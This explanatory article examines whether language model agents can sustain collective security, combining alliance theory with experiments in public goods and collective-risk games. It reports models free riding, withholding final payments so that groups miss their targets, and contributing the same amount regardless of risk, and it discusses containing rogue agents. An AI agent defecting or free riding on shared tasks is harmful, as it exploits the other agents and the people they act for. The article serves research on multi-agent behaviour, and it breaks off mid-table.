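# Can Language Model Agents Sustain Collective Security Against a Defecting Peer?

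## What is collective security, and what must a group of AI agents do to provide it?

Collective security is an arrangement in which the members of a group commit to act together against any member that attacks or exploits another. The idea comes from international relations. *Collective Security (political strategy)* (Dziak, 2024) describes an alliance of nations that agree not to attack one another and to respond when one of them breaks the pledge, by means ranging from diplomacy to sanctions to war. European thinkers proposed such arrangements as early as the 1600s. The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, and later the United Nations were standing institutions based on the idea.

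A newer question is whether AI agents can do the same. A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, repeatedly reads a situation and chooses actions. These agents can trade, write code, make bookings or send messages, and they increasingly do so among other agents. When one agent starts to exploit the rest, the others may be the only ones able to notice. Researchers have begun to test, mostly with games, whether the others would act against the exploiter even if doing so left them worse off.

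### When the offender is a member

The classic text on collective security is Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations. A member that went to war in breach of its promises automatically counted as having attacked every other member. The others promised to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it at once, and to help one another bear the losses from these sanctions. The League's Council had to recommend what forces each government should contribute, and it could expel the offender.

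Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, in force since 1949, looks much the same on a quick reading: an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. But NATO's members joined forces against an enemy outside the alliance, and Dziak accordingly files it under collective defence, keeping "collective security" for arrangements that hold the peace among the members themselves. (Dziak adds that NATO has moved some way towards the latter since 2005.)

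The difference matters because a member, unlike an outside enemy, may have a seat in the group's councils and may have paid into its budget. If that member defects, the group loses its contribution, and the defector may be able to vote on its own punishment. The Covenant's drafters anticipated the voting problem, so when the Council reported on a dispute, the votes of the parties to it did not count towards unanimity. Partners do turn on each other. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* reports that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that won a war since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other.

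The historical record of collective security is poor. The League settled several minor conflicts, but its weaknesses were plain by 1936 and it failed to prevent the Second World War. Dziak reports three standing criticisms: such schemes can turn small quarrels into international crises, they can give powerful states a new way to dominate weak ones, and members can refuse to do what they promised. The third is the most serious, because a commitment to punish depends on the members' willingness to carry it out.

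### Why the question arises for AI agents

Agents with different owners already share platforms and resources. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that humans may only watch, had over a million registered agents within days of its launch, and some of them began drafting a constitution for self-government (elsiejang1, *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*). Agents also increasingly act for people in dividing budgets, using shared computing power and negotiating over common resources, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives this as the reason for studying how they behave in groups.

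Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the problem with a story about a hundred fishing boats. After a radio warning of whales, 90 boats go home empty, while the other 10 keep fishing and return with full holds. Fewer captains will turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents will soon face the same choice, with no equivalent of a harbourmaster, no fines and no reputations to lose. Making each agent well behaved does not solve the problem, because well-behaved agents lose out to those that defect, as the 90 boats did.

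Some people hope that AI agents will keep one another in check. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026), an essay by Beren Millidge, describes how this could work among many AI systems of roughly equal power. If attack is no easier than defence, and a large enough share of the population is aligned (that is, has goals compatible with human ones), the rest can contain a single rogue AI and eventually shut it down, much as human societies live with a fair number of criminals. The essay also warns that where attack is much easier than defence, one rogue may do immense damage or take over, and that competition could erode the aligned majority's good conduct over time. Human societies also rely on police and courts to contain criminals, and somebody has to pay for them. Well-meaning agents would likewise fail to contain a rogue if each left the policing to others.

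This hope has already led to two hotlines, opened in September 2026, through which AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents (Euronews, *Got a rogue AI?*, 2026). But *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that agents which follow rules only when someone might catch them will follow them less as populations grow and agents observe each other less. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, from 15 pairs among six agents to 499,500 among a thousand.

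Testing agents one at a time cannot replace some form of collective check. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every input but make an unsafe system once they can send each other messages. Safety is therefore not "compositional", in the paper's term, and a group can be unsafe even if every agent in it passed its test. The proof concerns formal machines and does not estimate how often this happens with real agents.

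### Three kinds of defector and four tasks

A defector is a member that breaks the group's rule. It may be a free rider, which enjoys a shared benefit without contributing its share, an aggressor, which takes from others or attacks them, or a promise-breaker, which agrees to one thing and does another. One act can be of more than one type. The state in Article 16 that goes to war "in disregard of its covenants" is both an aggressor and a promise-breaker.

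Free riding, aggression and promise-breaking are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence and do different harm. A ledger of contributions makes a free rider easy to spot, and an aggressor usually leaves a victim who complains. A broken promise is detectable only if someone recorded what the parties agreed, and even then the promise-breaker may have an excuse. Free riding harms each of the other members a little, while aggression may ruin one member and leave the rest unharmed, which gives them less reason to get involved.

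To provide collective security against any of the three, a group must do four things. Its members must contribute to the defence before anything has gone wrong. They must then identify the offender, punish it even though doing so leaves the punishers somewhat worse off, and stop punishing at the right point.

Identifying an attack is hard, even for states with intelligence services. An analysis by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that under Article 5, all the NATO allies must first vote on whether an armed attack has taken place, and each then chooses its own response. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) connects the voting rule with both the credibility of deterrence and the risk of escalation. Suppose five members each recognise a real attack nine times in ten, each raise a false alarm one time in ten, and err independently. If all five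 must agree before the group acts, it responds to only 59% of real attacks and almost never to a harmless incident. If any one member can trigger action, the group responds to almost every real attack but also to 41% of harmless incidents. With a simple majority, it responds to 99% of real attacks and under 1% of harmless incidents. That result depends on independent errors, however, and five copies of the same language model may well make the same mistake at the same time.

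Ending the punishment gets the least attention. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 measures end once the United Nations Security Council has done what is needed to restore peace. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant has no such clause. If punishment ends too early, the offence is still profitable. If it goes on too long, it wastes resources on both sides and can turn the punishers into aggressors.

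Most experiments with language model agents test only one of these tasks, against one kind of defector. *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, for instance, tests only funding, using a game in which a group must raise enough money to avert a possible disaster. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests whether agents punish free riders, but includes no aggressors or promises. A model can do well in one such test and badly in another, so a claim that agents "cooperate" should specify the task and the kind of defector.

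### The public goods game and the two kinds of free riding

The standard tool for studying the funding task is the public goods game. Each of n members starts with an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally, whoever paid in. Member i ends up with

payoff of i = e − cᵢ + (m/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where m is larger than 1 but smaller than n. Because m exceeds 1, every token in the pot makes the group richer. Because m/n is less than 1, every token makes the member who gave it poorer. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* there are four players and each token returns 0.4 to each of them, so a contributor gives up 1 to get 0.4 back while the group as a whole receives 1.6. With endowments of, say, 20 tokens, four full contributors finish with 32 each. If one of them holds back, it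 finishes with 44 and the other three with 24. If all four hold back, everyone stays at 20.

Withholding the contribution itself is first-order free riding. An obvious remedy is a sanctioning institution, a rule that lets members pay a fee to reduce the income of someone who withheld. Human groups in laboratories often use such a rule and often contribute more because of it. But punishment creates another free-rider problem, because the punisher alone pays the fee while everybody in the group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. A member that contributes faithfully but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Such a member is awkward to deal with because it has broken no rule that the first institution can enforce, and punishing it takes another round of fees that members are again tempted to let someone else pay.

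### Six members and one temptation

Deterrence means preventing an offence by making the expected punishment larger than the gain. Suppose one member of a group of six can gain 10 by raiding the others, and each of those five would lose 4. Each of the five can commit in advance to impose a loss of 3 on a raider. Assume that the commitment is binding and visible, and that each member who makes it gives up 2 whether or not a raid occurs.

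Three committed members threaten a loss of 9, and the raider still comes out ahead by 1. Four threaten 12, and the raid no longer pays. For a total outlay of 8, then, the group can avoid losses of 20, which is an excellent bargain. Here is how it looks to a single member deciding whether to join:

| Others who have committed | Threat if this member stays out | Threat if it joins | Its net gain from joining |
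|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | −2 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | −2 |

A member gains by joining in only one row, where exactly three others have already committed and its own commitment is enough to deter the raid. If all five commit, any one of them can drop out, save 2 and still be safe. A member that joins when nobody else has committed spends 2 and still suffers the raid.

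So the group can settle into either of two stable states, one where nobody commits and one where exactly four agents commit and the fifth is just as safe without committing. Every agent would prefer to be the fifth, which is the free-rider problem. Getting from zero to four is a coordination problem, because the agents who commit first lose unless enough others follow. If a group fails to deter in an experiment, its agents may be selfish, or they may each have been willing to commit but not expected the others to.

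Doubt about whether others will commit can be enough on its own to prevent a collective defence. Suppose that members cannot talk, and each believes that the other four will commit independently with probability p. Its own commitment matters only if exactly three of them commit, which has probability 4p³(1 − p). This peaks at about 42%, when p is three quarters. The expected saving is then 0.42 × 4, or roughly 1.7, which is less than the 2 a member gives up by committing. So no value of p makes joining worthwhile, although the group as a whole stands to gain 12. It helps a good deal if the five declare their decisions publicly, one after another. The first can decline, and each of the remaining four then knows that the defence will fail without it. All four have reason to commit, provided each trusts those after it to reason the same way. Their commitments prevent the raid, although the burden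 is still unequal.

The sums also depend on the raid hurting everyone. If the raider instead took its 10 from one victim picked at random, each of the five would expect to lose 2. A member also gives up 2 by committing, so even one whose commitment decided the outcome would gain nothing by joining.

Without the advance commitment, members decide whether to punish only after the raid, when the raider already has its 10. Giving up 2 to make the raider lose 3 recovers none of that, so in a single encounter a self-interested member does not punish. A member tempted to raid can foresee this and expect no punishment. Strategists call this the problem of credibility, and states face it too. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank, argues that the United States has promised its allies more protection than its capabilities and interests warrant.

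A self-interested member has reason to punish after the fact only if doing so benefits it in future rounds. Suppose that the raid would recur every round unless four members punish it once, and that after each round there is a probability δ of another. A member whose punishment decides whether the raids stop gives up 2 now and saves 4 in every later round, an expected 4δ/(1 − δ). That is more than 2 when δ exceeds one third, so even a modest chance of another round can justify punishing. A member whose punishment does not decide the outcome saves nothing by punishing, so the problem of second-order free riding returns. This matters for experimental design because an agent that knows it is in the last round cannot recover what it gives up by punishing, and may be reasoning correctly if it declines.

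### When some members are stronger than others

Unlike the five defenders in the example, the members of real alliances are unequal. The economic theory of who pays in such alliances begins with *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), which treats defence as a public good among states because deterring an enemy protects every member, and protecting one more costs little. Each country therefore benefits from its allies' spending for free and cuts its own in response.

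Their illustration has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, with the same costs but different stakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a unit of defence costs 4 and that the next unit is worth 12 − D to Big Atlantis and half that to Little Atlantis, where D is the amount the two already have. Alone, Big would buy 8 units and Little 4. In alliance, Big buys its 8, and Little buys none because it already has more than it would have bought for itself. Another unit would then be worth 4 to Big and 2 to Little, a total of 6 against a cost of 4, so the pair would gain from somewhat more defence. Neither has reason to buy it, because each considers only its own benefit.

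Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from this that an alliance provides too little defence in total and that its larger members carry more than their share. They allowed an exception only to the second conclusion. In all-out war, a country may put everything it gains from its allies' efforts back into defence, as Britain did when American forces joined it, and smaller members then do not reduce their own efforts. Forces that a country keeps for its own reasons, including wariness of its allies, also add to the common strength, so some distrust within an alliance can leave it better armed.

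They tested the prediction about burdens on 14 NATO members, using 1964 figures. The rank correlation between a country's national income and the share of that income spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but far from perfect. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%, as the theory predicts. But Portugal, which had the second-lowest income, spent 7.7%, the second-highest share, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

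In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Lanoszka questions whether the small members were shirking, asking why a state would entrust its survival to others when alliance promises are so often broken. A state that appears to free ride may instead see little threat, or may have struck a bargain with the superpower. Similarly, an agent that contributes little may be exploiting the others, or it may have judged the danger small. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that both free riding and rivalry between partners make a coalition's power differ from the sum of its members' power.

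Olson and Zeckhauser said little about whether allies would fight. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models this uncertainty. In the model, a challenger considers overturning a status quo defended by a great power and any number of partners, and only each defender knows how much a war would harm it. Deterrence can weaken because partners free ride or because the defenders doubt one another's willingness to fight. Which of these problems weakens deterrence depends on how far the great power dominates the coalition.

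The six-member example helps show why dominance should matter, though it is much cruder than their model. If one defender can impose a loss of 12 by itself while still giving up 2, it will commit out of self-interest. The others can all free ride without harm, as long as the strong member means what it promises. If it can impose a loss of only 9, it needs one partner. It then can't be sure that any of the others will join, and each of them may be waiting for another to do so.

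Wolford and colleagues find that raising the great power's payoff from war both strengthens deterrence and increases free riding by its partners, so heavy free riding doesn't prove that a defence is failing. Adding members and adding capability have opposite effects on deterrence, and which one helps depends on the degree of dominance. More uncertainty about the great power's costs can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how firm its commitment was initially. Presumably, doubt emboldens a challenger that was sure of a response and makes one that expected none more careful. The paper uses the model to explain why American allies in Europe and East Asia reacted differently to Donald Trump's election in 2016.

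In both theories, the threat comes from outside the group that provides the defence. In collective security, it can come from a member, even the strongest one. In the example, a defender that can impose a loss of 12 without help protects everyone as long as the raider is someone else. If that defender becomes the raider, the remaining five face the original problem again, and four of them must commit.

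## Do agents pay their share of a common defence?

A common defence is often useless until it reaches a certain size. In the earlier six-member example, three commitments left the raid profitable, and it took a fourth to deter it. Economists call such a defence a threshold public good, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* explains that the group either meets the threshold or fails.

Researchers usually study such goods with the collective-risk game, in which a group must raise a fixed sum or face a possible disaster. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 with climate change in mind. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, they gave six people €40 each and asked them to raise €120 over ten rounds. The money raised would pay for a climate advertisement in a national newspaper. If a group fell short, its members risked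 losing everything they had kept.

The game can model collective defence if the target represents the cost of an adequate deterrent and the disaster represents an attack on a group without one. The fit is imperfect because a lottery, rather than an aggressor assessing the group's strength, decides whether the disaster happens. Members also cannot punish one another, and the only possible defectors are free riders.

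### The rules and the pivot

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, published in October 2026, describes the same game with language model agents as players. Each of six players starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, all six privately choose to give 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. They cannot talk. The target is 120, so an equal split (the "fair share") is 20 units each, or 2 per round. If the pool reaches the target, players keep whatever they did not give. If it falls short, a single lottery wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. Where x is one player's total contribution and X is the final pool, the player's expected payoff is

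40 − x, if X is at least 120

(1 − p) × (40 − x), if X is below 120

An equilibrium is a set of contributions where no player can do better by changing only its own. If the pool misses the target of 120, anyone who gave something would have done better to give nothing, so the only equilibrium that misses it is the one where nobody gives. If the pool exceeds 120, somebody could have given 2 less and the group would still have met the target, so that isn't an equilibrium. Any other equilibrium must have a pool of exactly 120. A player who contributes x to that pool keeps 40 − x. If it gives less, the group misses the target, so its best alternative is to give nothing, for an expected 40(1 − p). It therefore has no reason to change as long as x is at most 40p.

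At a risk of 0.4, that limit is 16 units, so six players giving 16 raise 96, short of the target of 120. At 0.5 the limit is 20, and six players giving 20 raise exactly 120. The threshold is one half because the target is half of the 240 units that the players hold between them. Above the same threshold, the group as a whole also does better by meeting the target than by giving nothing. Meeting it exactly leaves each player an average of 20 units, while giving nothing leaves each an expected 40(1 − p), which is also 20 when p is one half.

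Above the pivot, unequal splits can also be stable. At a risk of 0.9 the limit is 36, so three players could give 36 each while the other three give 4 each. But giving nothing remains an equilibrium at every risk below certainty, so rational players facing a 90% chance of ruin can still fail to fund their defence if each expects the others not to pay.

Within a group, an agent that gives less than the others ends up with more money, since all six share the same pool and face the same lottery. Giving can only lose an agent money when the risk is zero, or when the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. Neither caution nor concern for the group can explain a contribution in these situations, so they help distinguish a habit of giving from a response to danger.

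### What five models gave

The researchers ran 3,950 games with five production models, one per company: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They chose models that a business might plausibly run in large numbers. In 550 games, six copies of one model played together (self-play) at eleven levels of risk. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, which are simple programs that follow a fixed rule. Another 1,500 games mixed copies of two models. The remaining 900 were self-play games with altered prompts, altered settings or added questions.

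A group that maximised its expected payoff would give nothing below a risk of one half and 20 each above it. The models in self-play did nothing of the kind:

| Model | Mean given at zero risk | At 10% risk | At 90% risk | Games reaching the target, all risks | Attainable payoff lost, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
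| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Four of the five models gave about the fair share at every positive risk. The exception was Grok, which gave far more than its share at all risk levels. Its groups reached the target in about the seventh round on average and kept paying, so Grok had the worst loss in the table despite a perfect success rate. When there was no risk, and therefore nothing to protect, only Luna withheld its money, and it returned to the fair share at a risk of 10%.

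People behave quite differently from the agents, responding to the risk but often missing the target. In Milinski's experiment, no group reached the target at 10% risk and half did at 90%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that most groups missed by a small margin, the worst possible outcome, because they lost most of the money and got no protection for it. The Claude, Gemini and Grok groups reached the target in every game at 90% risk, but at 10% they spent at least 120 units to avert an expected loss of 24.

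Strong caution could explain all of the models' steady giving at positive risk. A player who fears ending up with nothing may prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40, and caution that strong isn't absurd. But caution cannot explain giving at zero risk, where the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40.

The models also seem to have understood the rules. In separate calls that did not affect play, they answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. The researchers also asked which plan had the higher average payoff, giving 2 in every round and reaching the target or giving nothing and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%, and their answers switched with the risk as they should. Yet the same players gave an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen always answered that giving nothing had the higher average payoff, but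 still gave about 18 units. An agent's correct account of a threat is therefore poor evidence of how much it will contribute to meeting it. However, the question made the comparison much easier by setting out both outcomes in full, whereas a player choosing a move must work out what the others will do.

Some language models do respond to incentives. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in a three-player public goods game without a threshold. Cooperation rose with the multiplier on contributions and collapsed in the final rounds. The models may have responded to incentives partly because this game has no target they could divide by the number of players.

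### What a selfish goal changed

The standard prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* gives players no objective, but its wording favours giving. It describes the pool as a "climate account", uses the word "must" about the group reaching the target, and twice suggests an equal split. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* removed these features to see which mattered.

Deleting the hints made no model give appreciably less. Qwen gave nearly twice as much without them, so its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, while their average payoff fell by half. Replacing the loaded words with neutral ones also left most of the giving at zero risk in place. What did change it was an opening paragraph telling the player that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff":

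| Model | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing when contributing was pointless, but still contributed in full when the risk was only 10%. Only Luna gave little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. The 7.7 units it gave at low risk were still wasted, because none of those groups reached the target.

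At 90% risk, telling agents to be selfish mostly didn't stop them from funding a common defence. Nine of ten Luna groups reached the target with the selfish goal, compared with seven under the standard prompt and four under neutral wording. This agrees with the theory, because above the pivot a selfish player should contribute its share if the others are contributing theirs. Qwen was the exception, giving about half the fair share and never reaching the target. All of these groups were in self-play with a single phrasing of the goal, so the results don't show what happens when only one agent's owner tells it to be selfish, which is the more likely situation on a shared platform.

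### Beside partners who never change

The scripted partners show how a model reacts to others' conduct. Three kinds always gave the same amount (0, 2 or 4), and a fourth copied the group's average. The researchers checked all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves to find the best reply to each kind. The best reply to five partners who never give is to give nothing, because one player can raise at most 40 of the 120 units needed. Giving nothing is also the best reply to five who always give 4, because they will pass 120 without help.

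Every model gave something in all 500 such games. Across all 1,000 scripted games, 186 were exactly optimal, and in each of these the optimum happened to be the fair share of 20. The test is severe because the models did not know that their partners were scripts, and might reasonably have given early on to see whether the others would follow. Contributions made after the outcome was settled, usually from the seventh round, are harder to justify. Claude, Gemini and Luna gave almost nothing by then, while Qwen and Grok each gave 11 or 12 more units to a fund that could no longer succeed.

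Qwen also gave more in total when playing with five free riders (29.9 units) than with five fair-share players (18.1). Claude, Gemini and Luna gave less with free riders, while Grok gave about 30 units either way. It matters for collective security that a member stops paying into a fund that is bound to fail, because it might have been able to spend the money on its own protection.

### One missing payment

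In self-play, Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games because 95% of its copies paid nothing in the tenth round. They had paid 2 in nearly every round through the ninth, and all 110 games would have reached the target if every player had repeated its ninth-round move.

One player with this habit is enough to make a group miss its target when the others pay exactly their share. If five players give 20 each and one gives 18, the pool is 118, which is 2 short of the 120 needed. At a risk of 0.9, each of the five has 20 units left and a one-in-ten chance of keeping them, for an expected payoff of 2. The defector has 22 left, for an expected payoff of 2.2. If it had made its last payment, all six would have kept 20. Qwen left the pool at exactly 118 in 47 of 50 games with five partners scripted to pay their fair share.

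The defector saved 2 units and gave up an expected 17.8, so skipping the payment was hardly clever exploitation. Skipping is more profitable than paying only if 22(1 − p) is more than 20, where p is the risk, which means the risk must be below one in eleven. The lowest positive risk in the experiment was 10%, so skipping was profitable only when there was no risk. Since skipping was already unprofitable at every positive risk, a fine might do little to prevent it. Qwen skipped its last payment 93% of the time, both when the payment was decisive and when the others' fair shares would have sufficed, which suggests that the round number triggered the skip rather than the state of the pool.

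Luna's groups failed in a different way. Luna skipped its last payment in only 2% of cases when the payment was decisive, but in 53% when the other five players could reach the target by paying 2 each. As in the six-member raid example, each player gains by skipping if the others pay, but the group misses the target if too many skip. Groups that were ahead of schedule, with 110 to 118 units after nine rounds, reached the target only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for groups exactly on schedule, with 108. If the pool stands at 110 and each of the six players independently skips with probability 0.53 and otherwise pays 2, the chance that at least five pay, as the target requires, is about 8%.

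A message such as "I'll pay this round" might prevent this kind of failure. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication led to better outcomes when people played a game of this type, although it did not change how genuine free riders behaved.

The other protection is for players to give more than their share. Five Gemini players with one Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, though all-Gemini groups never missed it. Five Luna players with one Qwen reached it in 9 of 30. But five Claude players or five Grok players with one Qwen reached it in all 30 games. Claude tends to give about 21 units, slightly more than its share, so five Claude players and a Qwen giving 18 contribute 123 in total. Grok's margin is many times larger than necessary.

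At a risk of 0.9, one skipped payment in the last round cuts the group's total expected payoff from 120 to 12.2. An extra payment of 2 gives the group enough margin to prevent this, so it benefits the group if the chance of a skip is above roughly 2%. The player who makes the extra payment keeps 18 for certain. Without it, that player would keep 20 if nobody skips and an expected 2 if another player does, so paying extra benefits the player only if the chance of a skip is above 11%. Between 2% and 11%, the extra payment benefits the group, but no self-interested player would make it. Claude's slight overpayment provides this margin, although it looks wasteful in self-play.

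### Which models would survive among the others?

Operators may drop models that earn little and copy those that earn more. The researchers simulated this using the payoffs from their mixed groups. If the whole population is one group of six, the process favours the model that contributes least, because it always earns more than its groupmates. At a risk of 0.9, Qwen got the largest long-run weight, and the population reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

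With 30 agents who meet in random groups of six, Gemini takes over completely at moderate and high risk. The payoffs at a risk of 0.9 show why. In a group of one Qwen and five Geminis, Qwen defects and earns 9.5 on average, while the Geminis earn 9.2. Qwen is ahead only of the Geminis in its own group, because Geminis in a group without Qwen earn 20. If one of the 30 agents is Qwen, each Gemini shares a group with it 5 times in 29 on average and earns about 18.1 overall. Even in a population of one Qwen and six Geminis, the Geminis average about 11, which is still more than Qwen earns.

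However, at 10% risk, where missing the target does little harm, Qwen wins in both populations. The winner also depends on which models compete. Without Gemini, Luna takes over the larger population at moderate and high risk.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) at first seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers had three small models write strategies in words and then turn them into code, so that hundreds of agents could play with little computation. Half the strategies came from prompts asking for a "collective" attitude (or a synonym such as "altruistic") and half from prompts asking for a "selfish" one. In each of the 20 rounds of their collective-risk game, each player chooses whether to give up 1 unit. If at least half the group does so, everyone receives 2 units. Players see only how many others contributed in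 the previous round.

The collective strategies contributed too much here as well. The group does best when exactly half its members contribute, and welfare peaked when only about half the strategies were collective. Willis and colleagues then let 512 simulated users copy the choices of users who earned more. In groups of four, the share of users choosing collective strategies settled at 18%, and welfare settled at 57% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64, the figures were 9% and 23%.

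The benefit of a large population in one study is compatible with the harm from large groups in the other, because *Cooperation Without Adaptation* varies the total number of agents while six at a time share a fund, and Willis and colleagues vary how many share it. If every other member contributes with probability one half, a player's own contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four and about 10% of the time in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another, so a group of contributors can visibly prosper and attract imitators. Both results favour many small defence funds over one that covers everybody, at least where agents or their owners copy what succeeds.

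### Is steady giving a strength?

There is a good case that reliable contributors are useful even if they contribute for no good reason. In the raid example, independent doubt about the others was enough to make joining unprofitable at every level of belief. Steady givers remove that doubt. A player who is sure that the other five will give 20 units each knows that its own 20 decide whether the group reaches its target, and it gains by giving them if the risk of loss is above one half.

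But agents also give less when others contribute reliably, much like the small allies whose free riding Olson and Zeckhauser described. Luna gave 10.5 units on average beside five Grok players, compared with 19.1 beside five players of other models. Gemini's and Claude's contributions beside five Grok players fell to 14.6 and 16.1. Most of their reduction came after the pool had reached 120, when stopping harmed nobody, whereas Luna held back mainly while the pool was still short. Groups of five Luna players and one Grok player reached the target in 77% of games, no better than the 78% for Luna without Grok.

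The agents' failure to adjust to the level of threat is a more serious weakness. A group that gives the same amount at 10% and 90% risk will overspend on minor dangers, and an adversary could drain its resources by making small threats look as though they needed a large response. The steady amount also seems to come from dividing a known target by the number of players and rounds, whereas real defenders rarely know exactly how much will deter an attacker. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a game closer to that situation. Ten agents give up to 20 tokens a round to a project that pays nothing until their combined contributions pass 800, a figure the agents never see. It then pays each of them 40 tokens in every remaining round. An agent cannot compute a fair share, so it has to judge how much the protection is worth and how long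 the others will keep contributing.

More capable models may also contribute less dependably. The versions of Qwen and Grok that played do not reason at length before answering, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites evidence that reasoning models can free-ride more in public goods games, and that cooperation sustained by repeated play weakens when the other players differ. An operator who wants a dependable fund from the models tested so far would do best to state the target clearly and set it somewhat above what the defence costs. In a game of fixed length, this margin has to be in place before the last round, because the other players cannot respond to a payment missed in that round.

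## Will agents pay to punish free riders, and do they punish the right ones?

The players in the collective-risk game could not punish free riders. Other experiments add a sanctioning institution, which lets players pay to fine one another. How people behave under these rules is the natural benchmark for language model agents.

### What people do

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that peer punishment sustains cooperation in public goods games. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* gives figures from their 2002 study and from a 2008 study by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. In the 2008 version, four people play ten rounds with 20 tokens a round. Without punishment, people first give about half their tokens, then give less and less until they give about 3 in the final round, compared with about 15 when punishment is allowed.

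In the earlier raid example, a self-interested member had no reason to punish after a single encounter. People often punish anyway, which Fehr and Gächter (2002) call altruistic punishment. People also come to prefer groups that allow sanctions. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players choose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. Players initially tended to choose the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds 93% had joined the group with them. Contributions averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens, and players gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

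Herrmann and colleagues found that people punish contributors as well as free riders, and that how often they punish contributors varies between societies. This antisocial punishment can be revenge by free riders against the contributors who fined them, and it can cancel the benefit of sanctions. An experiment with agents therefore has to record whom they punish as well as how much they spend on it.

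### A choice between two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) adapts the 2006 experiment for language model agents. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins a group with sanctions or one without. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members.

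Agents have another 20 tokens for the sanctioning stage, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another after seeing the contributions. One token buys either a reward, which gives the recipient 1 token, or a punishment, which takes 3 tokens away. Agents cannot talk. They see up to five rounds of history, but the labels change every round, so they cannot track repeat offenders. Each agent finishes the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes.

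The researchers tested four conventional models and three reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one of these, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. All the runs took place between January and March 2025, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

| Model | Mean given (of 20) | Choices to join the sanctioning group | Choices to give 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Mean payoff per round |
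|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
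| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

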